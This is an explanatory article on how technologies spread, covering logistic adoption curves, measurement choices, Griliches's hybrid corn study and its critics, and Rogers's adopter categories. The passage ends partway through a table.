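# How fast new technologies spread: S-shaped adoption curves, the evidence for acceleration, and generative AI

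## How is the spread of a technology measured?

The diffusion of a technology is its spread through a population of possible users over time. The users may be people, households, firms or whole countries. Some adopt a technology years before others, and some never do. An adoption curve plots the share of possible users who have adopted the technology against time. For technologies that catch on, the curve usually looks like a stretched S, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again as it nears its highest level. Researchers in economics, sociology and marketing have drawn such curves for hybrid corn, new drugs, washing machines and mobile phones, and recently for generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that produce text, code or images on request.

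The common belief that each new technology spreads faster than the last can mean several things, and figures that support it in one sense may contradict it in another.

### From invention to widespread use

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter in placing diffusion third, after invention and innovation. Invention is when someone first makes the technology work. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, follows the convention that innovation is the first public use of a new product, process or practice, which for a consumer good is roughly its market launch. A technology may launch in one country long before it is first used in another, so economists who compare countries also record an adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention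 and its arrival in a given place. Widespread use comes later still. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, observe that invention often looks like a single event, whereas diffusion looks continuous and rather slow. Widespread use therefore has no natural date, and anyone dating it has to choose a level, such as a quarter of households, and note when adoption reaches it.

### Breadth and intensity

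Measures of a technology's spread can capture the breadth of adoption, meaning how many possible users have adopted it at all, or the intensity of use, meaning how much those adopters use it. Economists call these the extensive margin and the intensive margin. A count of computer owners measures breadth, so it treats someone who switches a computer on once a month to pay bills the same as someone who works at one eight hours a day, while a count of hours measures the difference in intensity between them.

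Total use of a technology equals the share of people who use it times the average use per user. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, give the example of bank cards: card transactions per person equal the share of people who hold a card times the average number of transactions per holder. A country can have a larger share of users than another but less use per person. If 80% of adults in one country own a computer and use it for half an hour a day, while 40% in another own one and use it for two hours, the first country has twice the share of owners but half the use per adult, at 24 minutes a day against 48.

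The problem is acute for firms because, as Comin and Mestieri point out, traditional statistics count a company as an adopter whether one of its workers uses the technology or all of them do. The adoption curve for firms can therefore level off when use within those firms has barely begun.

Surveys that record how intensively people use a technology are rare, especially for poor countries and distant decades. Economists instead divide national totals by population or output, which gives figures such as telephones or kilowatt-hours per head. These figures combine how many people use a technology with how much each of them uses it, and they do not typically follow the S-shaped curve that the share of adopters does. Their units also differ between technologies, so they cannot be compared directly. One way to make them comparable is to convert them into years, by counting how long ago the United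 States last had the level that another country has now. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, a usage lag of 13 years.

The term "extensive margin" is not always used the same way. In an earlier paper, *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2010) used it for the adoption lag, while Fink and colleagues use it for the share of possible users who have adopted. A reader who moves between the two papers can easily mistake a statement about delay for one about breadth.

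### The logistic curve

For shares of adopters, the function that researchers fit most often is the logistic curve:

P = K / (1 + e^-(a + bt))

Here P is the share that has adopted by time t, and e is the constant 2.718. The parameter K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. It can be below 100%, because some possible users will never find the technology worth having. The slope, b, determines how fast adoption rises. Changing a shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape. Adoption reaches half its ceiling, P = K/2, at time −a/b. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) used the function to summarise the differences between American farming regions with three numbers for each region: an origin, a slope and a ceiling. The origin is the date when adoption begins, which Griliches put at the 10% mark.

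A little rearranging shows what the formula implies about growth. Dividing those who have adopted by those who eventually will but have not yet done so gives

P / (K − P) = e^(a + bt)

With b at 0.5, this ratio grows by about 65% every year, from the first year to the last. Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating with respect to time leads to

dP/dt = b × P × (1 − P/K)

Growth in any year is thus proportional to both the share already reached, P, and the remaining distance from the ceiling, 1 − P/K. Growth is slow early on, when there are few adopters, and near the end, when few people are left to adopt. It peaks at bK/4, when adoption is halfway to the ceiling. The equation doesn't necessarily describe users persuading non-users, because curves of this shape can also arise when nobody imitates anybody.

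The equation also shows why people looking at the same curve can disagree about whether adoption is speeding up. The total number of users rises throughout, but the number of new users per year rises only until the midpoint and then falls. The percentage growth rate, dP/dt divided by P, falls from the start, from nearly b towards zero. For similar reasons, Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable. For example, even if half of all new cars sold this year are electric, most cars on the road may still burn petrol.

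To get a duration out of the slope, researchers commonly take the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. At 10%, the ratio P / (K − P) is 1/9, so a + bt equals −ln 9. At 90% the ratio is 9, and a + bt equals ln 9. The exponent has to rise by 2 ln 9 between the two dates, and it rises by b each year, so the climb takes

2 ln 9 / b ≈ 4.39 / b years

Two hypothetical technologies, A and B, follow logistic curves with slopes of 0.8 and 0.5. The time each takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling is 4.39 divided by its slope, or about 5.5 years for A and 8.8 years for B. This calculation is convenient because it doesn't depend on the ceiling, but it can mislead for the same reason. If A levels off at 40% of households and B at 80%, A adds 8 percentage points a year at its fastest (0.8 × 40 / 4) and B adds 10 (0.5 × 80 / 4), even though A has the steeper slope.

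The 10% and 90% marks are a convention. Griliches described slopes by the time adoption takes to climb from 12% to 88%, which is 4 years when b is 1 and 8 years when b is 0.5. Levinson showed in *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (2026) that several rules for dating the start and end of rapid growth, some based on the geometry of the curve, amount to choosing different pairs of percentages. Technology A's rapid phase lasts 5.5 years by the 10%-to-90% rule but 3.3 years by a rule that runs from about 21% to 79%. Durations from studies that use different windows therefore need to be converted to a common window before they are compared.

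The logistic curve is symmetric, so its slowdown mirrors its start, but the spread of a real technology may not follow that pattern. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found very similar S-shapes. It described them with a different function, the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which forecast better than popular alternatives.

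The ceiling is the more awkward problem because it is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose technology B starts in 1% of households and has a ceiling of 80%. After four years, 6.8% of households have it. With a ceiling of 40% and the same start and slope, the share would be 6.4%, a difference that would be hard to detect in an ordinary survey. After ten years, the shares would be 52% with the higher ceiling and 32% with the lower one.

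### What "faster" can mean

With these pieces in place, three claims come apart that writers on technology often run together.

One claim is that fewer years now pass between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. This interval, called the adoption lag, covers only the period before the adoption curve begins.

Faster spread can also mean a steeper climb in adoption. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a study of American household appliances, defines speed as the time a product takes to go from one level of penetration to a higher one, and measures it by the logistic slope. A product that sells little for a decade still counts as fast if its sales then rise steeply.

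The remaining claim is that newer technologies take fewer years from launch to reach a fixed mark, such as a quarter of households or 100 million users. Journalists like this measure because it needs no curve fitting. But it combines the slow early years, the slope and the ceiling in one figure, so it cannot show which of them has changed. The time taken to reach a fixed number of users also depends on the size of the market, since 100 million people is a large part of the population of the United States but little more than 1% of the world's.

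Two hypothetical technologies, A and B, show how the conclusions can differ. A reached the market 6 years after its invention, and B after 20 years. At launch, 0.1% of households adopted A and 1% adopted B.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Invention to launch | 6 years | 20 years |
| Slope (b) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling (K) | 40% of households | 80% of households |
| 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 5.5 years | 8.8 years |
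| Launch to 25% of households | 8.1 years | 7.2 years |
| Launch to 50% of households | never | 9.8 years |

A had the shorter wait, and its adoption rises more steeply. B takes about a year less from launch to reach a quarter of households, partly because it has a larger first group of buyers and a higher ceiling. Only B ever reaches 50% of households. Each product is therefore faster by some measure.

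### Start dates and denominators

Researchers also have to decide which year to count from. Fink and colleagues date the invention of the personal computer to 1973. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, count from 1981, when IBM released what they treat as the first mass-market model. In a 1984 government survey, 25% of American workers said they used a computer for their job. The computer therefore took eleven years to reach a quarter of workers if counted from 1973, but only three if counted from 1981. The survey question mentioned only "a computer", so it would also have counted people who used terminals connected to larger machines, which were in offices well before 1973.

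A single list of invention dates can mix different kinds of starting point. Fink and colleagues date solar power from 1954, when Bell Labs created the silicon photovoltaic cell, but fourth-generation mobile networks from 2009, when the service went on sale in Norway. The adoption lag for solar power therefore includes all the years of development between laboratory and market, while the lag for mobile networks starts after that work was finished. Part of any difference between the two lags comes from the choice of dates. This choice doesn't affect the slope, because moving the start date shifts a curve sideways without changing its steepness.

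The choice of denominator, the population of possible users, can change the answer just as much. If 40 households in a town of 100 households and 250 people own a computer, and one person in each of them uses it, adoption is 40% by household and 16% by person. In another example, ten firms employ 1,000 workers in total, 910 of them at the largest firm. If only the largest firm adopts a program and gives it to all its staff, adoption is 10% of firms and 91% of workers. If every firm buys the program for a single clerk, adoption is 100% of firms and 1% of workers.

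Some denominators hide how widely a technology eventually spread. The Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy* describes the S-curve as current use plotted as a proportion of final use. Every curve drawn this way ends at 100%, whether the technology ended up in all homes or in a third of them. The numerator can also include people who don't use the technology. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues count the people who live within reach of a signal, some of whom own no phone.

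Economists who study production often measure shares of output or capacity instead of counting users. Hall measures the spread of the electric motor in American manufacturing by its share of total horsepower, which rose from about 4% in 1898 and levelled off at around 90%. A factory that installed one small motor beside its steam engine would barely change that share, but it would count fully as an adopter in a tally of factories with electric power.

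Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, used farm records from Iowa to plot separate curves for the share of corn land under hybrid seed, the share of farmers who had tried the seed, and the share who planted nothing else. Almost no farmer planted a whole crop with hybrids the first time, so the curve for trying the seed ran ahead of the curve for switching completely, and the two give different dates for when Iowa "adopted" hybrid corn.

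## What did Griliches learn from hybrid corn?

Zvi Griliches was a graduate student at the University of Chicago when he began studying hybrid corn, a case that economists of diffusion still argue about. The US Department of Agriculture had estimated the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each state for every year since 1933. In Iowa the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940, while in Alabama it did not reach 10% until about 1948. Griliches explained such differences mostly by profit. Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to earn the most, and farmers switched fastest where they had the most to gain.

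### A method of inventing

Wind normally carries pollen between corn plants, and breeders call corn grown this way open-pollinated. Farmers used to save seed from their best ears for the next planting. To make a hybrid, breeders first fertilise plants with their own pollen for four or more years and discard the poor ones, producing uniform but weak "inbred lines". Crossing two unrelated lines restores the lost vigour, and some crosses yield much more than the original varieties.

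George Shull proposed this way of raising yields in 1908, and Edward East reached similar conclusions independently. The seed was too expensive to sell because it grew on one of the weak parent plants, which produced little of it. In 1918 Donald Jones, of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, suggested crossing two crosses, which made the seed cheaper because it grew on vigorous plants. Farmers still had to buy new seed every year because yields fell significantly if they replanted seed from a hybrid crop, as Sutch explains in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption* (2011).

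A hybrid that did well in Iowa could fail in Alabama. Each hybrid thrives only where the growing season is the right length, and that length depends largely on latitude, so a new hybrid was more likely to succeed east or west of its original area than north or south of it. Breeders in the Southeast also faced insects and diseases that were less of a problem elsewhere. Suitable hybrids therefore had to be developed separately for each area, and Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". He separated two delays that a national adoption curve combines: the delay before breeders and seed companies supplied a hybrid that suited an area, and the further delay before farmers there planted it.

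### Fitting the curves

Griliches first tried to explain each year's share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in each Kansas district by how profitable hybrids had been there in the previous year or two. A time trend alone accounted for about 90% of the variation between 1940 and 1954, and profitability added only 1 to 4 percentage points. He called the results "uniformly dismal". He decided that the yearly figures were points on a path towards a new level of use, and that he should instead explain when the path began, how steeply it rose and where it ended.

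To get those three numbers he fitted logistic curves. The choice was partly one of convenience, since another S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal, would have fitted about as well. He estimated the ceiling, K, by eye. On logistic graph paper, which has a scale that turns a logistic curve into a straight line, he plotted the data for an area and varied K until the points roughly lined up. He then estimated a and b by ordinary least squares from the straight-line form of the curve:

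log(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

Griliches used only observations between about 5% and 95% of the ceiling, because small data errors matter a great deal outside that range. He did this for 31 states and 132 crop reporting districts, which are the Department of Agriculture's groups of counties within each state.

For Iowa he reported an origin of −4.34, a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 1.00, with time measured in years from 1940. At the origin, the 10% mark, a + bt equals −2.2, which gives the missing parameter:

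a = −2.2 − (1.02 × −4.34) ≈ 2.23

In 1935, t is −5 and a + bt is −2.87, so the curve gives 1 / (1 + e^2.87), or about 5% of the acreage. The recorded share was 6%. In 1940, t is 0 and the curve gives 1 / (1 + e^-2.23), or about 90%, which was also the recorded share.

The table shows his estimates for Iowa and four other states. The last two columns follow from the formulas for the logistic curve.

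| State | Origin | Slope (b) | Ceiling (K) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Fastest yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1935.7 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 | 26 points |
| Illinois | 1935.5 | 0.79 | 100% | 5.6 | 20 points |
| Kansas | 1940.4 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 | 11 points |
| Mississippi | 1944.8 | 0.36 | 60% | 12.2 | 5 points |
| Alabama | 1947.8 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 | 10 points |

Alabama started twelve years after Iowa, took twice as long to climb and was heading for a lower ceiling.

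In all but two of the 31 states, the curves accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the transformed data. Griliches advised readers to take these figures "with a grain of salt". They leave out the extreme observations, and the data may have had some of the S-shape built into them. The department based its estimates on questionnaires that only about 30% of farmers returned, and its instructions to state statisticians amounted to "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." Griliches read the statisticians' correspondence and concluded that the instructions had made little difference, because the statisticians gave much more weight to the farmers' answers. Even so, the close fit is weaker evidence for the logistic shape than it appears.

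### Why seed reached some areas first

Griliches attributed the differences in origin to seed suppliers. A company deciding where to expand next would consider how much seed it could sell in an area, how much selling it would cost and how much breeding work remained. He measured potential sales by "market density", the corn acreage that would probably end up planted with hybrids, divided by all the land in farms. Density also affected selling costs. In the Corn Belt, salesmen calling on individual farmers sold almost 90% of the seed. In the South, farms had few acres of corn and were far apart, so companies sold through stores.

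The amount of breeding work depended heavily on the public experiment stations, which developed inbred lines and whole hybrids and released them to seed producers. The Minnesota and Wisconsin stations began early and did more than the importance of corn in their states would suggest, which helps explain why hybrids moved north faster than south. Most southern stations produced little of value until the mid-1940s. Some areas also used state police powers to protect local producers from outside seed companies.

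This part of the account has the weakest statistical support. Denser markets got hybrids earlier, but the correlation between density and start date was only −0.44 across states and −0.55 across districts. An area's start date correlated more closely with the earliest start among its neighbours. Density falls fairly steadily with distance from the centre of the Corn Belt, so the correlation could exist because companies sought out the best markets or merely because hybrids spread outwards from where they began. When Griliches grouped districts by start year, the correlation strengthened to −0.82, partly because averaging districts with the same start date cancels out the exceptions. When he grouped them by the length of season their hybrids needed, which avoids this problem, the correlation was −0.69.

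Two historical cases support Griliches better than the correlations do. Jones made his breakthrough in Connecticut, but commercial production took off a thousand miles away in the middle of the Corn Belt, where the largest market was. The southeastern corner of Pennsylvania reached the 10% mark before any of the districts around it. It had the densest corn acreage in its vicinity, and nothing about its neighbours explains its early start. Executives of the major seed companies also told Griliches that market size was one of the main things they considered.

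Supply delays explain most of Alabama's lag behind Iowa. By the fitted curves, Iowa reached half its ceiling late in 1937 and Alabama early in 1952. Alabama's later origin accounts for about 12 of those 14 years, and its flatter slope for the other two. Breeders and seed companies did not offer most farmers in the Southeast a good hybrid until the middle of the 1940s, so low adoption in Alabama in 1945 is not evidence that farmers there were slow to accept new ideas.

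That argument assumes the 10% mark is a fair sign that good seed was on sale, but an area could also reach the mark late because its farmers held back. Griliches checked the 10% dates against official yield tests, which show when hybrids first clearly outperformed the older varieties in each area. The two sets of dates put the areas in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The 10% mark came about two years later on average, so farmers' hesitation may have delayed it somewhat, but far too little to explain a gap of twelve years.

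### Why some areas climbed faster and higher

Griliches argued that once good seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended on how much farmers gained by switching. He took hybrids to yield about 15% to 20% more than open-pollinated corn everywhere. A 20% advantage adds 8 bushels an acre on land that used to yield 40, but only 4 on land that used to yield 20, while the seed costs about the same. A larger gain gives farmers more reason to switch and is easier to see. Because yields vary with the weather, a farmer comparing two fields needs fewer seasons to notice a difference of 8 bushels than one of 4.

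To test this he related the slopes to two features of each area, the average number of acres of corn per farm and the average yield before hybrids arrived. He first multiplied each slope by the ceiling, so that it measured progress in percentage points of all corn acreage. Across the 31 states the result was:

bK = constant + 0.006 × (acres per farm) + 0.017 × (pre-hybrid yield)

By this estimate, the adjusted slope was 0.17 higher for every 10 additional bushels per acre of pre-hybrid yield, and 0.06 higher for every 10 additional acres of corn per farm. For comparison, the adjusted slope was 1.02 in Iowa and 0.41 in Alabama. Together, the two variables accounted for 66% of the variation between states and, in four versions of the regression for the districts, between 57% and 69% of the variation between districts.

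Griliches also added an official index of the level of living in each state to his regressions, because sociologists had suggested that social and economic status affected how readily people took up new techniques. The index's coefficient was negative in one version and positive in another, and statistically insignificant in both. He inferred that social differences between individuals largely cancel out in comparisons of whole areas, but rural sociologists disputed this.

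Griliches acknowledged that it was very hard to tell slow acceptance in a "poor corn area" from slow acceptance by "poor people". The regressions cannot separate the two, because prosperous farming areas had high yields, large farms and better-off people. His best counterexample to the "poor people" explanation was the western edge of the Corn Belt, in Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas, where the land was poor for corn and adoption was slow, although the farmers were not especially poor.

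Pre-hybrid yield is also only a stand-in for the gain from switching. Griliches had three direct sources on how much better hybrids did: a government survey from 1939 to 1941, reports by farmers who grew both kinds of corn, and experiment station trials. Where he compared them, they showed no relationship to one another. He used the farmers' reports, averaged over several years, in two of the district regressions, and pre-hybrid yields did slightly better. So the regressions establish that good corn areas switched faster. It is reasonable to infer that they switched faster because the extra profit was larger, but the logic of the farmer's choice supports this more than direct measurement does.

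The ceilings followed a similar pattern. The share approached 100% where the average gain was large enough for every farmer to expect a profit, but stayed lower where the gain was small, because some farmers would have lost money by switching. In marginal areas, many families grew corn only to feed themselves and a few animals, often on their worst land, and had no use for a bigger crop. By 1959 the share in the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota had settled at roughly 30% to 60%. Acres per farm and pre-hybrid yields accounted for 71% of the variation in ceilings between states, but only 39% between districts, even with capital per farm added.

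### What the fitted curves leave out

Griliches described the logistic as a "summary device", a little more sophisticated than an average. The curve shows how fast a district switched to hybrids, but not why one farmer switched in 1936 and a neighbour in 1939. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, objects that the study has no model of each farmer's decision. To get the full benefit of hybrids, a farmer might need fertiliser tanks, a new well and enough cash to buy seed again after a failed harvest. These costs are a greater burden for a small farm than for a large one. Some farmers could have known everything about hybrids and still been right to wait, and David's own models of adoption start from this possibility.

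David also questions the use of states as units. When districts start at different times, the curve for the whole state is flatter than the curves for its parts. Griliches knew this, and Illinois is an example in his tables. Seven of the nine districts he fitted there had slopes above 0.9, but the state's slope was 0.79 because two southern districts started about four years after the leaders. The state figure alone makes most Illinois farmers look slower to switch than they were. Comparisons of national adoption curves have the same problem, since a large and varied country can have a flat curve even if each of its regions changes quickly.

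Forty years later, Griliches (1998) wrote in his *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* that he had been "not entirely happy" with a curve that depended only on time. He pointed to the abandoned Kansas model, in which better seed and falling prices would have driven adoption.

The ceilings were another weakness, because Griliches estimated them by eye while adoption in the South was still rising. Suppose Alabama was heading for 100% rather than the 80% he estimated. His curve for the state gives 20% of acreage in 1950 and 65% in 1955. A logistic curve through the same two points with a ceiling of 100% has a slope of 0.40 instead of 0.51, so the estimated speed drops by a fifth with no change in the data. Multiplying the slope by the ceiling, as he did in his main regressions, removes nearly all of this error, because the product is 0.41 with the 80% ceiling and 0.40 with the 100% ceiling.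 *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) used more recent data, improved estimating techniques and alternative measures of the rate of diffusion to reassess how far profitability explained the differences between states. Griliches published a reply the same year.

### Did hybrids pay in the early 1930s?

Sutch challenges Griliches's economic argument. Griliches took his figure of 15% to 20% for the yield advantage of hybrids from sources published in the 1940s and 1950s. Sutch instead used trials that Iowa farmers ran for the state's experiment station, growing both kinds of corn in adjacent fields. Between 1926 and 1933 hybrids yielded 9.3% more on average, and only 7% more in the district that adopted them first. A 9.3% gain is 3.6 bushels an acre at Iowa's average yield of 38 bushels, and 5.7 bushels on the better-run farms in the trials, which averaged 61.

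A bushel of hybrid seed cost about $6 in the Depression and planted three acres, so the seed cost $2 an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932. A farmer needed more than six extra bushels an acre to cover the cost of the seed, which was more than even the good farms could expect. In an earlier version of the argument, *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* (2008), Sutch put the figure at nine bushels because he assumed that a bushel of seed planted only two acres.

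This result is partly consistent with Griliches's account. The price of 32 cents comes from years when hardly anyone planted hybrids. In 1933 they covered about 0.1% of the nation's corn acreage. If corn sold for twice as much, a farmer would need only about three extra bushels for the seed to pay, which an average Iowa farm could expect. Farmers who avoided the seed while it was unprofitable behaved as Griliches said they would. But Sutch's figures do undermine Griliches's assumption that hybrids had the same advantage from the beginning, and so the idea that the early delay was simply the time farmers needed to notice that advantage.

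Sutch argued that farmers bought the seed before it was profitable partly because of salesmanship and official promotion. Pioneer Hi-Bred, the leading seed company, gave some farmers free seed for half their land and took half of the extra crop as payment, so the company carried the risk. Henry A. Wallace, who had founded Pioneer, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and kept a financial interest in the company while his department campaigned for hybrids. The department's 1936 yearbook advertised yield gains of "up to 35 Percent".

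Hybrids in the Iowa trials withstood the drought of 1936 much better than the old varieties did, and demand for hybrid seed jumped. Between 1936 and 1937 the hybrid share of acreage rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois. Sutch regards this surge as the tipping point because the profits from it paid for research that produced hybrids worth buying in ordinary years too.

The size of the jump alone is weak evidence of a drought effect. Griliches's fitted curve for Iowa has no term for drought, yet it rises by 17 points between those two years, although he fitted it to data that include both years. Indiana, which largely escaped the drought, gained 17 points in the same year.

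A better test is Sutch's comparison of 44 Corn Belt districts, which relates the year each district reached 40% adoption to its normal yield and to the share of that yield it lost in 1936. Both effects were statistically significant. He estimated that a district that lost half its normal crop reached 40% about nine months earlier than one that lost nothing, while a district whose normal yield was 10 bushels higher reached it about two and a half years earlier. The drought appears to have sped up adoption, but normal yield, which Griliches had emphasised, mattered most in determining the order in which districts switched. However, Sutch took his adoption dates from Griliches's fitted curves, which would have smoothed out part of any sudden response to the drought.

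Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, used unpublished records from Griliches's archive to test Sutch's claim that hybrids resisted drought. The claim held in the Iowa trials, where extreme drought widened the hybrids' lead by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the specification. It did not hold in data from a wider set of districts, where hybrids averaged 51 bushels an acre and open-pollinated corn 41 between 1937 and 1941, and extreme drought reduced both without significantly changing the gap. In reports from farmers who grew both kinds side by side between 1939 and 1953, extreme heat if anything narrowed the gap. Meyers and Rhode conclude that hybrids raised yields across a wide range of weather, much as Griliches had assumed, and that drought resistance was specific to Iowa in the Dust Bowl years. However, their wider data begin after the 1936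 drought, which is the most important one for Sutch's argument, so they cannot show how hybrids performed outside Iowa that summer.

They also criticise Griliches for ignoring the price of seed. Hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as open-pollinated seed in the late 1930s, but only about 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s. Alabama farmers therefore switched when hybrid seed was relatively much cheaper than it had been for Iowa farmers, yet they took twice as long.

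## What did Ryan, Gross and Rogers add about people and communication?

Iowa farmers with similar land and seed prices could still switch to hybrid corn ten years apart, a gap that regional differences in profit cannot explain. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, two rural sociologists at Iowa State College, investigated it by asking farmers how they had heard of the seed, when they had planted it and who had persuaded them. They published their results in 1943, fourteen years before Griliches published his. Everett Rogers, who did his doctorate at the same college, later built a general theory of adoption on their approach.

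### Interviews in two Iowa communities

The Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station paid for the study because it wanted future farm innovations to spread more easily, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Gross interviewed farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross set out to learn why the seed had spread so completely and why some farmers had held back.

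Rogers (2003) reports in *Diffusion of Innovations* that only 10% of 259 farmers had adopted hybrids by 1933, but 40% had by 1936 and all but two by 1941. The earliest adopters had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling than the rest. They also made more trips to Des Moines, about 75 miles away.

Most farmers knew about hybrid seed for years before they relied on it. Rogers puts the average time from first hearing of the seed to adopting it at nine years, while Iowa State College's *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (1955) puts it at seven. Bohlen and Beal's *The Diffusion Process* (1957) gives about five years from first hearing to first trying. Different end points may explain part of the disagreement, since farmers typically took another three or four years after their first planting to switch their whole crop. Adding those years would bring Bohlen and Beal's figure close to nine.

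The sources also disagree about the size of the first planting, but all describe a small trial. Rogers gives about one acre, Bohlen and Beal give six, and Iowa State College mentions a single bushel of seed, enough for three acres at the planting rate Sutch used. Griliches, who plotted Ryan's data, noted that first-time users became bolder only very late in the process. Perhaps they could risk more because their neighbours had already tested the seed, although the hybrids on sale had also improved by then.

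The typical farmer first heard of hybrid seed from a salesman, but farmers most often named neighbours as the people who had persuaded them. Salesmen mattered more to early adopters, who had few experienced neighbours to ask, and neighbours mattered more to late ones. Ryan and Gross concluded that each farmer's success with the seed gave others a new reason to try it.

Ryan and Gross's evidence that neighbours influenced farmers to plant hybrids is suggestive but incomplete. They did not ask farmers which neighbours they had consulted, so nobody can check whether those neighbours had planted hybrids first. Rogers regards this as a missed opportunity, since the study covered whole communities. He also claims that after 1935 nothing could have stopped hybrids from spreading further, but the interviews cannot establish this. Corn prices were recovering from Depression lows and drought struck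 in 1936, so many farmers might have switched in those years without encouragement from their neighbours.

### How a person decides

In the 1950s, researchers who studied farmers, teachers and doctors worked largely apart. In *The Origins and Development of the Diffusion of Innovations Paradigm*, Valente and Rogers (1995) trace how Ryan and Gross's approach spread among rural sociologists in the Midwest and then beyond them. Rogers brought these lines of research together in the first edition of his book, in 1962. He treated diffusion as a form of communication. A new idea creates uncertainty, and people reduce that uncertainty by seeking information, above all from people like themselves who have already tried the idea.

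Rogers divides an individual's decision about an innovation into five stages. In the knowledge stage, the person learns that the innovation exists and roughly how it works. In the persuasion stage, they form a favourable or unfavourable attitude towards it. In the decision stage, they choose to adopt or reject it. Implementation follows, when they put it to use, and then confirmation, when they look for reassurance and may still give it up.

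People rely on different sources as they move through these stages. Bohlen and Beal combined 35 American studies of farm families and found that people most often first heard about an idea from mass media, and least often from salesmen and dealers. When farmers considered whether an idea would suit them, they turned mostly to neighbours and friends. They suspected dealers and the media of pushing products, and information in the media was often too general to apply to one farm. Salesmen were therefore unusually prominent in the hybrid corn study, probably because hybrid seed had a sales force behind it.

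These stages describe people who choose for themselves. In an organisation, a manager may introduce an email system without giving staff much say. Rogers observes that such "authority decisions" generally produce the fastest adoption, although employees may find ways round them.

### What makes an innovation attractive

Rogers lists five attributes that affect how fast people adopt an innovation. An earlier version of the list appears in *Adopters of New Farm Ideas*, a bulletin he wrote with Bohlen, Coughenour and others. Most of the examples below come from that bulletin.

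| Attribute | Meaning | Example from farming |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it seems than what it replaces | Practices with high, quick returns spread faster |
| Compatibility | How well it fits people's values, experience and needs | Farmers proud of straight rows were slow to plant along the contours of a hill |
| Complexity | How hard it is to understand and use | Spreading more fertiliser is simpler than learning a new way to apply it |
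| Trialability | How easily people can test it on a small scale | A farmer can try a weedkiller on one patch, but cannot build a small part of a milking parlour |
| Observability | How easily others can see the results | Neighbours can see sprinkler irrigation, but some poisons kill rats out of sight in their burrows |

All of these speed adoption except complexity, which slows it. Rogers considers relative advantage and compatibility the most important. Relative advantage includes convenience and prestige as well as money, so the profitability that Griliches emphasised is one part of it. An innovation can score well on one attribute and badly on another. Hybrid corn was easy to try on a small plot, but it made the skill of judging seed redundant. Bohlen and Beal point out that farmers respected for that skill had to give up that status when they began buying hybrids.

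Adoption depends on how potential users perceive an innovation, which makes the theory hard to test. Researchers who ask people about a product they already use may mistake satisfaction that came from using it for the reason people adopted it.

### Opinion leaders and critical mass

Opinion leaders are people whose advice and example often influence others informally. They are not usually the first to adopt, because people tend to see the boldest members of their community as odd and discount their judgement. Opinion leaders follow local norms more closely, so they adopt fairly early if those norms favour change but may lead the opposition if they do not.

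Rogers illustrates the importance of opinion leaders with a public health campaign in a Peruvian village of 200 families. Over two years, a health worker visited 21 families between 15 and 25 times each, but she persuaded only eleven of the village's families to boil their drinking water. By local custom, only sick people drank boiled water, and the women who did boil it included one the villagers considered sickly and another they considered an outsider. Rogers blames the failure partly on the health worker's neglect of the village's opinion leaders. That is plausible, but the custom was itself a serious obstacle, and without a comparable village where the leaders supported the campaign, we can't tell how much difference their support would have made.

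An innovation reaches what Rogers calls critical mass when it has enough adopters for its spread to sustain itself. He observes that adoption curves typically "take off" at about 10% to 20% adoption, when conversations between users and non-users become common. The bend in the curve is weak evidence for this, since any logistic curve appears to take off around that level.

Critical mass is easier to demonstrate when one person's adoption depends directly on other people's. Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues give the example of rural electricity, which a farmer could not get until enough neighbours wanted it, because the supplier needed a minimum number of customers to offer an affordable price.

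### Five categories of adopter

Rogers sorts adopters into innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. He assumes that the number of people adopting in each period follows a normal curve, which is symmetric and bell-shaped. He separates the groups by cutting the curve at fixed distances from the average adoption date, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the dates are spread).

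The table gives the exact area of each slice next to Rogers's rounded figure. The last column applies the cuts to a normal curve drawn through the two Iowa figures of 10% in 1933 and 40% in 1936. That curve has an average adoption date of 1936.7 and a standard deviation of 2.9 years.

| Category | Position on the curve | Exact area | Rogers's figure | Iowa hybrid corn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than 2 standard deviations before the average | 2.3% | 2.5% | Before 1930.9 |
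| Early adopters | 1 to 2 before | 13.6% | 13.5% | 1930.9 to 1933.8 |
| Early majority | Up to 1 before | 34.1% | 34% | 1933.8 to 1936.7 |
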